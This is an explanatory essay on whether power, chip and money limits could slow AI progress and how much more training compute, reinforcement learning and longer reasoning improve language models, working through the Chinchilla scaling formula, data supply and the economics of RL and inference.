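# Whether energy and compute costs could slow AI progress, and what more compute and longer context buy

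## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks on a computer all build on that ability. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by giving them more computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, reports in its overview *AI scaling* that more compute, power and data have consistently improved performance.

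Compute comes from specialised chips that are expensive and use a lot of electricity. This raises a doubt about supply, because progress would slow if power, chips or money ran short, as they may. A separate doubt, about returns, is that more compute and longer inputs may only refine what models already do. People often confuse the two doubts, although evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other.

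### How developers build and run a model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a stack of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3 models have from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and chip speed in FLOP per second. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six, because training must also work out how to change every parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare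 and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the model's parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. The average error is called the loss. According to Bengio and colleagues, repeating this over trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

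Developers then refine the base model, partly by showing it good examples and partly by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL training, the model attempts a problem, sometimes taking many thousands of steps. A grader scores the result, and that one score strengthens or weakens every step that led to it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that RL uses so much compute because the attempts are long and each teaches the model little. He also repeated hearsay from social media that developers now use more compute for RL than for pretraining, but Bengio and colleagues class the refinement stage as only moderately compute-intensive. Most developers disclose too little about their training for an outsider to check the claim.

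Inference means running the trained model. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute per question and often get better results. Inference scaling means improving results by using more tokens or more attempts after training. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. It must hold everything the model takes into account while it answers, including the question, any documents, the output of its tools and its own earlier steps. Processing text in the context does not change the model's parameters.

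Developers also use compute for research, in trial runs that test a new method before they commit a full training run to it. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI power demand is split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, and leaves open how that split will change. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' finding that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development, if the final training run counts as research and development.

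Power is the rate at which energy is used, and energy is the total used over time. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW) of power for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, and a three-month training run at the same draw uses about 2.2 TWh. A country can generate plenty of energy over a year and still lack power where and when a data centre needs it, so a national total in TWh is not enough to determine whether a developer can switch on a given site.

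### The supply argument

1. AI progress has come mainly from growth in compute.
2. Growth in compute needs growth in power, chips and money.
3. Power, chips and money cannot keep growing at the recent rate.
4. So AI progress will slow.

The argument is about the rate of AI progress. It would still be right if models kept improving for decades, as long as they improved more slowly than before. It also assumes that nothing else will make up for the missing compute, though people seldom state this premise.

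A chart of compute and AI performance rising together is weak evidence that compute drove the progress, because training methods improved over the same years. A fairer test varies the compute and holds the method fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tries this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training algorithms. The answer also depends on which compute is counted. Bengio and colleagues write that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. Someone who counts only pretraining will conclude that compute matters less than it used to, when part of it has moved to these later stages.

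A given amount of AI work takes less power, fewer chips and less money when better hardware or software gets more out of each chip. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips had grown 2.6-fold. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks such gains are nearly exhausted. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers argues that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, peaked in performance per cost around 2018, and that later improvements came from one-off features such as arithmetic with fewer digits. Comparing FLOP per dollar and FLOP per watt across successive chip generations is a way to test this argument.

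Training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines whether power, chip manufacturing, data, or a "latency wall" could limit further growth. The latency wall is a cap on training speed caused by unavoidable delays inside the computation. The usual supply argument leaves out data and latency, so training could hit a limit even with enough electricity.

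A slowdown could also happen without a physical shortage. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* starts from the premise that investors would rather grow in steps and look at the returns than commit a trillion dollars at once. Its best guess is that each tenfold step adds about a year to the wait between plan and product, because renting chips takes days while building a new chip factory takes years. If that is right, the slowdown should appear first in a company's total stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing at the old pace for another year or two by taking compute from experiments and inference.

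The argument's unstated premise concerns substitutes for compute. The most likely substitute is algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching the same performance with less training compute. But finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast assumes that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so a compute shortage slows AI progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic improvement. They call this assumption contestable. The assumption itself rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on existing hardware.

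There is some historical evidence for each side. Sutskever pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs. He added that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, answered that the field took up the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Finding out that the transformer was the right design therefore took more compute than inventing it.

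### The returns argument

1. More training compute makes a model better at the kinds of things it already does, without adding the abilities it lacks.
2. A longer context lets a model consult more material in one session, which is not the same as learning from it.
3. Further progress depends on the missing abilities.
4. So progress will be incremental even if compute and context keep growing.

Sutskever's version is milder than this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he granted that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, and of the belief that it would transform everything he said "I don't think that's true." The ability he finds missing is generalisation: models need far more examples than people do, and carry over less of what they learn. For Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the bottleneck is continual learning, that is, lasting improvement from experience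 on the job. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.)

Patel also does not expect longer contexts to fill the gap. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a summary of an interview with him, gives his two reasons: models start afresh with every session, and the compute needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, rises with the square of the context's length. Only the first is about returns, because the second is about cost and would no longer apply if long contexts became cheap.

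Good evidence about training compute would be a larger model that solves a kind of task on which a smaller one, built by the same method, fails completely. Such cases are hard to interpret, because the same models can look incremental or startling depending on whether one plots average performance or a single skill. Bengio and colleagues describe how models became abruptly better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to go step by step, while overall performance was rising smoothly. For context, one would compare a model that has weeks of records in its window with a model whose parameters have changed through the same experience. For the missing abilities, the evidence would be whether firms that adopt AI get stuck without them or find ways around them.

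### Why each argument can fail without the other

Compute could run short while adding more of it would still improve models a great deal. Dettmers's position is close to this. He accepts that scaling improves models, but in December 2025 he gave it only one or two more years because better chips no longer offset its rising cost. Compute could also be plentiful while the returns from adding more fall, which is closer to Sutskever's view that computers are now big and ideas are scarce. More power plants and chip factories would address a shortage of compute, while falling returns would call for research.

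Forecasts do not always separate these arguments. Bengio and colleagues reproduce four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the scenario where progress slows, developers struggle with continual learning and also face hardware and energy bottlenecks. If that scenario came true, it would not show which argument was right.

The only real connection between weak returns and short supply is financial. If new models earn too little, companies may cut their investment, which would lead to short supply. These returns are commercial, and they can be weak even when a model improves as expected. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had improved about as much as the scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate performance to compute, would predict.

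Epoch AI has published on both sides of the supply question. Its lead-time essay makes the supply argument, as do Dettmers and a forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, while Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that all the main inputs will probably keep growing to the end of the decade. Dan Fu of Together AI, a cloud-computing company, disputes Dettmers's hardware limit on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the step from scarce compute to slow progress, and Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* defends it. Sutskever and Patel make the returns argument, and so, much more bluntly, does the forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*. A reply to Patel, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, holds that models could transform the economy without continual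 learning. The heads of the AI companies also disagree. In quotations collected in *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks AGI may still need one or two big innovations, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic reads the pace of improvement as pointing to 2026 or 2027.

### How researchers measure capability

Both arguments are about "progress", and four measures of it recur in the debate.

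The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model, which lets people compare models that were never run on the same tests. Its weakness is that a single score hides how uneven models are, since they can excel at hard problems and fail at easy ones.

The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds how long a task takes them when a model succeeds at it half the time. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time and gives a much shorter horizon. The tasks are tidier than real work because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they leave out incomplete information, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others. The results may therefore overstate what models can do.

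ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or, in the latest version, by exploring a small game without instructions. The series is the most direct test of the criticism that models cannot handle unfamiliar problems, but scores depend on both the model and the software around it.

FrontierMath is a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from olympiad level to research questions that can take a specialist days. The problems have definite, checkable answers, so scoring is straightforward. But experts disagree about whether skill at such problems carries over to fields where answers are harder to check, which limits what can be concluded from a high score.

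## What more training compute buys: the scaling laws

The returns argument is easiest to test in pretraining, because developers can plot models' loss against training compute and fit a formula to the points. Two studies that did this, from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, shaped how the industry built its models. Few people dispute their main finding, that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but there is disagreement about how much a lower loss is worth.

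### Two studies with conflicting advice

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured the loss on text held back from training. The loss followed power laws, so multiplying an input by a fixed factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5% if there was enough data, and using ten times the compute cut it by about 11% (an exponent of about 0.05). The shape of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a model with 6 layers was within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers, after correcting for a small difference in size.

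They also asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so the same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on more. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares this to photography, where a wide aperture with a short exposure can let in as much light as a narrow aperture with a long one. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

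Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used more than 400 training runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters, and reached a different answer. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. At every budget, loss fell as model size increased and then rose, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to fit the data and one that is too large uses up the compute before it has trained on enough text. The model size with the lowest loss changed with the budget in a way that implies parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

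The disagreement came largely from how the teams trained their models. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a model measured partway through had not yet had its small final adjustments, and its loss looked worse than if they had planned the run to end there. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this helped produce the conclusion that size should grow faster than data. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such small models can be. Lourie, Cho and colleagues could see no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Bad settings hurt larger models less, but even after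 careful tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to a much larger scale.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did worse in only four subjects. It was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and because these were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

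*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users therefore train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio implies.

### The Chinchilla formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

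loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The term A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name a novelist will give the next character. E is estimated from the fit, since no one can train the ideal predictor and measure its loss.

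The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding both to E gives a loss of about 1.94. The table extends the calculation to more compute, with each tenfold increase split equally between parameters and tokens.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
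|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

A loss of 1.94 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely options. Training with a hundred times the compute reduces that number to about six, and it cannot go below 5.4.

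Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, so the gains shrink from 0.07 to 0.05 to 0.04. To gain 0.07 at every step, a developer would have to multiply its compute by ten for the first step, by about 35 for the second and by several thousand for the third. No amount of compute could achieve a fourth such step, because it would take the loss below the floor.

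The constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI replicated the analysis using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the position and colour of the dots in one of the original charts. The published formula fitted these points poorly and implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Part of the error came from rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data penalty by around 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from fitting software that had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed.

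The corrected fit is 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. Its optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice still holds. But the loss floor is higher, so more compute can remove less of the loss. With the new constants, the first three rows of the table become 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have mistaken the reliability of scaling laws for large returns on compute. Charts of scaling laws usually have logarithmic axes, on which a power law looks like a straight line, so it is easy to miss how much compute each improvement takes. In the first chart of Kaplan and colleagues, the loss halves from 6 to 3 while the compute grows a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed rises with the 20th power of the accuracy. Ord notes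 that computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow with even a much smaller power.

On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord described the factor of a million as the increase in compute needed to halve the remaining error. That is right for the 2020 formula, which has no floor, so all loss counts as error. In the Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, about a hundred times the compute halves the part of the loss above the floor, but no amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94. A hundredfold increase is still larger than the step to GPT-3 or to GPT-4, each of which, by Ord's figures, used about 70 times the compute of the model before.

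Ord thinks better algorithms do not remove the paradox. They reduce the compute needed for a given loss by some factor but leave the exponent unchanged, so each improvement still takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum reply, accepts this but disputes its implications. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, developers gain a tenfold rise in effective compute, or one row of the table, every 1.6 years without spending more. The reply also points out that a sceptic could have made the same case in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. The threefold figure is the weak point, because algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute for experiments.

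The more basic reply to the paradox, which Ord also makes, is that a low loss matters only as a means to more useful AI systems. The value of these systems to their users could rise much faster than their accuracy at predicting text, in which case a company might profit from each step even as the steps became more expensive.

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a rough sense of how much a small change in loss can matter. By the published formula, their losses differ by less than 0.06, which is less than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. With the corrected constants, the difference is even smaller. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks. Other differences between the models may account for part of the improvement.

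A comment under *Slowdown After 2028* suggests why the last small reductions in loss could matter so much. Once a model has mastered what appears often in its training text, it can improve further only by learning things that appear once in a hundred billion tokens, and then rarer ones. Learning each of these barely lowers the average loss, but it may determine whether the model is useful to someone who needs it to know about a rare disease or an obscure programming library.

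### How well loss predicts task scores

Loss is only a stand-in for usefulness, and it often doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do on an individual task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

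Some of this irregularity comes from the measurements themselves. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used different answer choices, among other details. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because its models were too similar in loss. The choice of text for measuring loss also matters, since switching between web pages and computer code changed which of two training datasets looked better for a question-answering task.

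Two models can have the same average loss while one is better at predicting numbers and the other at predicting names. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by about 2 percentage points on average, an error 44% smaller than that of the usual method, which relies on the average loss. At least some behaviour therefore seems unpredictable only because averaging the losses discards useful information.

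The link is much tighter when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* reports that the choice of pretraining data determines how loss on one kind of text translates into loss on another, while model size and even large differences in architecture have little effect. The 2026 study of small models relies on this result, which means that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their design.

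This makes loss a good guide for a developer scaling up a fixed recipe, but a poor way to compare models from different companies, or from different years at one company, because their data differ. It also weakens both Ord's paradox and the reply to it. The curve does not show which tasks will improve, so neither side can use it to determine the value of a further drop in loss.

### Why efficiency has to keep doubling

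The scaling laws count FLOP, but a developer pays for chips and electricity. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) calls the compute in the scaling formula "logical compute", meaning the work that training would take if every parameter were active and every number had the same precision. A training run's energy use is its logical compute divided by an efficiency, which covers the chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the design of the model and the software that keeps the chips busy. For instance, a model that activates only some of its parameters can stay on the same loss curve while using less energy.

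The argument, published in March 2026, is that each further cut in loss takes a multiple of the previous logical compute. If the yearly supply of power and hardware stays fixed, logical compute can grow by multiples only through gains in efficiency. Progress can therefore continue at the same pace only if efficiency keeps doubling, similar to the repeated doublings of Moore's law, around which the chip industry organised itself.

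Lu's formula shows how much efficiency gains matter. With a fixed yearly budget and Lu's exponent of 0.063, ten years of accumulated compute would remove about 14% of the loss above the floor if efficiency stood still, 25% if it doubled every two years, and 31% if it doubled every 16 months, a rate that an earlier study found for image-recognition algorithms. These results are sensitive to the exponent. The published Chinchilla constants imply an exponent of about 0.15, which would raise the three figures to 31%, 50% and 59%.

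Efficiency gains are required only if budgets are fixed. So far, developers have sustained progress partly by buying more chips and power every year, and Lu accepts that larger clusters can provide some of the gains. The argument matters most once budgets stop growing, when efficiency would be the only source of further multiplicative gains. Lu's evidence that efficiency can keep up is also mixed. The most striking figure, a 280-fold fall in two years in the price of a given exam score, measures the price of running models, and Lu warns against comparing it with the figure for training algorithms.

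### Whether there is enough text

The D in the formula is the amount of training text, which developers have to find. At the Chinchilla optimum, the number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion.

In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* compared this need for training data with the supply. Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, unfiltered for quality. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two models from 2025, reported training them on 36 and 40 trillion tokens respectively, each more than 25 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

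Newer designs need more text than the old rule suggests. Many recent models are sparse models, or "mixtures of experts", which save compute by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The forum post cites measurements in which a sparse model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. For a model that uses a thirty-second, the factor is about six. The post multiplies this factor by 40 tokens per parameter, the optimum Meta reported for Llama 3, to get 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparser model.

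A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would become possible in 2026 according to the post's forecast, needs about 115 trillion tokens at the old ratio of 20. At a ratio of 240 it needs 400 trillion, more than all of Common Crawl. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around 2028, would need 1,400 trillion at the same ratio. On these assumptions natural text runs short towards the end of the decade, though a developer could use a ratio below the optimum and accept a somewhat higher loss.

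Repeating text in training can partly make up for a limited supply. In experiments from 2023, training a model on the same text up to about five times was nearly as good as training it on the same total amount of new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Repeating 40 trillion tokens five times would therefore be about as useful as training on 200 trillion new tokens. One commenter doubts that this result carries over, because the experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and a dataset forty times larger may already repeat the same ideas in different words. The author replies that ordinary scaling laws already include that kind of redundancy, which is one reason returns diminish.

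The laws assume that additional text is like the text already used, but developers presumably use the best text first, so the formula may overstate how much the next trillion tokens will help. But good filtering can make up for some of the missing text. In one case in the 2023 experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset beat training once on the full dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a study that found that the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters was lower with better data.

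Synthetic data, meaning text that models write for other models to learn from, is the remaining option, and its value is harder to estimate. The forum post suggests that such text could be worse for a model than the sixtieth repetition of its best real text. The reply to Ord offers a more hopeful view. It says synthetic data might help start a new round of scaling, because a model that thinks about a problem for a long time can produce better text than it would write immediately, and its successor can learn from that text. This should work best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, because a developer can then discard the mistakes. The Chinchilla formula cannot show which view is right, because its constants come from human text.

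### GPT-4.5 as a test

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known attempt to go well beyond GPT-4 through pretraining. The forum post puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the models of GPT-4.5's generation at possibly 3 × 10²⁶, or 15 times as much. Ord, in *The Scaling Series*, describes the increase as one more factor of ten, and neither figure comes from OpenAI.

The published Chinchilla constants imply that a 10- to 15-fold increase in training compute should remove about a third of the loss above the floor. The 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should have removed about half. Anyone who expected another improvement that large was therefore expecting more than the formula predicts, even assuming it holds so far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. According to Bengio and colleagues, GPT-4.5 roughly met the forecast, but OpenAI withdrew the model.

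Ord takes the episode as a sign that scaling up pretraining has stalled, and suggests a shortage of good data as a possible cause. He adds that the scaling law may still hold, with loss falling as predicted, even if the gains no longer justify the expense. The cost of running the model probably also played a part, since it rises with the number of parameters and GPT-4.5 had to compete in 2025 with smaller models trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

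GPT-4.5 is thus decent evidence that pretraining still improved models in 2025, but by too little to attract enough buyers at that price. But it is only one model, and OpenAI has published too little about its size and data for anyone to check how close it came to making the best use of its compute.

It is hard to tell from public evidence whether pretraining gains have resumed in 2026. Models have kept improving, but *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (August 2026) describes how the meaning of "scaling" has shifted from parameters and compute to data quality, and then to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. When a developer changes all of these between models, readers can't tell from a better score how much of the gain came from pretraining. Comparing base models that differ only in pretraining compute would show this, but leading developers seldom publish such comparisons.

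## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning: returns and costs

The RL training used for GPT-4.5's smaller competitors raises the cost of making a model, and the longer reasoning it produces raises the cost of every answer. If both give poor returns, as Ord argues, developers have lost their main substitute for larger pretraining runs.

### How training on checkable tasks works

RL training suits tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure:

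1. The training program picks 48 maths problems from a set of about 53,000, and the model writes 16 attempts at each. An attempt can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of solution.
2. A checker scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts at the same problem. If 4 of them are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
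4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the positive attempts become more likely and those in the negative attempts less likely.
5. The updated model attempts the next batch.

Subtracting the average means the model learns only from differences between its attempts. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, each one gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues leave such problems out of the calculation, and permanently drop any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time. RL training therefore needs a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and that supply shrinks as the model improves.

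### Why each attempt teaches so little

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Chinchilla is about as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options, so each token supplies nearly three bits of information (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8), or about 40,000 bits over 14,000 tokens of text. A pass-or-fail score for an attempt of the same length supplies, on average, at most one bit, when the model has an even chance of success, and only 0.08 bits when its chance is 1%.

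Ord estimates that RL reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 compared with pretraining. This may overstate the disadvantage, because some information is more useful than other information. Much of the information in a text reflects the author's incidental choice of words, while the score on an attempt shows whether a method worked.

Developers can get more information from each attempt by scoring the intermediate steps as well. But as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out, the scoring models need their own inference compute.

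### How models come to reason at greater length

Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's reasoning even though the basic procedure doesn't reward length. An attempt in which the model happens to check a calculation or try a second method is more likely to end in a correct answer, so training strengthens these habits, which use more tokens. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off long attempts because growing outputs made training unstable. Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed the model's early progress but led to a higher final score.

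Developers can also train models to be brief. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL training with a penalty for long reasoning. On some tests, including AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. It then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its solutions again and improved further.

Much of the benefit of early RL training came from longer reasoning. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. With the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

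### How to read a chart of score against the logarithm of compute

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both charts had a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor.

On such a chart, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Suppose a model scores 20% with one unit of compute and gains 30 points per tenfold increase. It will score 50% with ten units and 80% with a hundred, so the first 30 points take 9 extra units and the next 30 take 90. As on the charts of scaling laws, the straight line makes this growth in the compute needed easy to miss. Ord considers such returns characteristic of brute force. The line must eventually flatten,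 since no score can exceed 100%, and is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve.

When scores are plotted against the logarithm of compute, halving a line's slope squares the compute multiple needed for the same gain, rather than doubling it. If a line takes 100 times the compute to gain 60 points, one half as steep takes 10,000 times.

### Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference

In the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep. Ord concludes that matching the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute takes about a hundredfold increase in RL compute.

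The same rate fits OpenAI's later charts. Across o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. The rate predicts a similar saving, by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. GPT-5 shows a similar threefold saving over o3 on a coding benchmark and a science exam, but this is weak evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL compute went into GPT-5. Ord notes only that a further tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

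Ord then estimates how much RL compute would match the step from one GPT generation to the next. Two earlier studies, one of them on board-game programs, found that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Combined with Ord's rate, this implies that matching the step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. This result is much less certain than the rate because it combines two rough estimates from different kinds of systems.

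### Why RL looked cheap at first

According to Ord, RL gave a good return on compute only because developers started with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. When the share is that small, even a large increase in RL hardly changes total training compute.

The developer pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone uses the model. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million, RL training costs $1 million, and an answer costs 1 cent. At Ord's rate, a tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same improvement as tripling the reasoning tokens, which would add 2 cents to every answer. The table shows how many answers the model must give before the extra training is cheaper.

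| RL budget | Extra training cost | Total training cost multiplied by | Answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $9 million | 1.1 | 450 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 1.8 | 4.5 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 5.5 | 45 billion |

A popular chatbot could quickly recover the cost of the first increase, but the third pays off only if the model gives 45 billion answers before a better one replaces it. By contrast, having more users doesn't reduce the cost per answer of longer reasoning. However, the developer can reserve longer reasoning for the questions that need it, an advantage the table leaves out.

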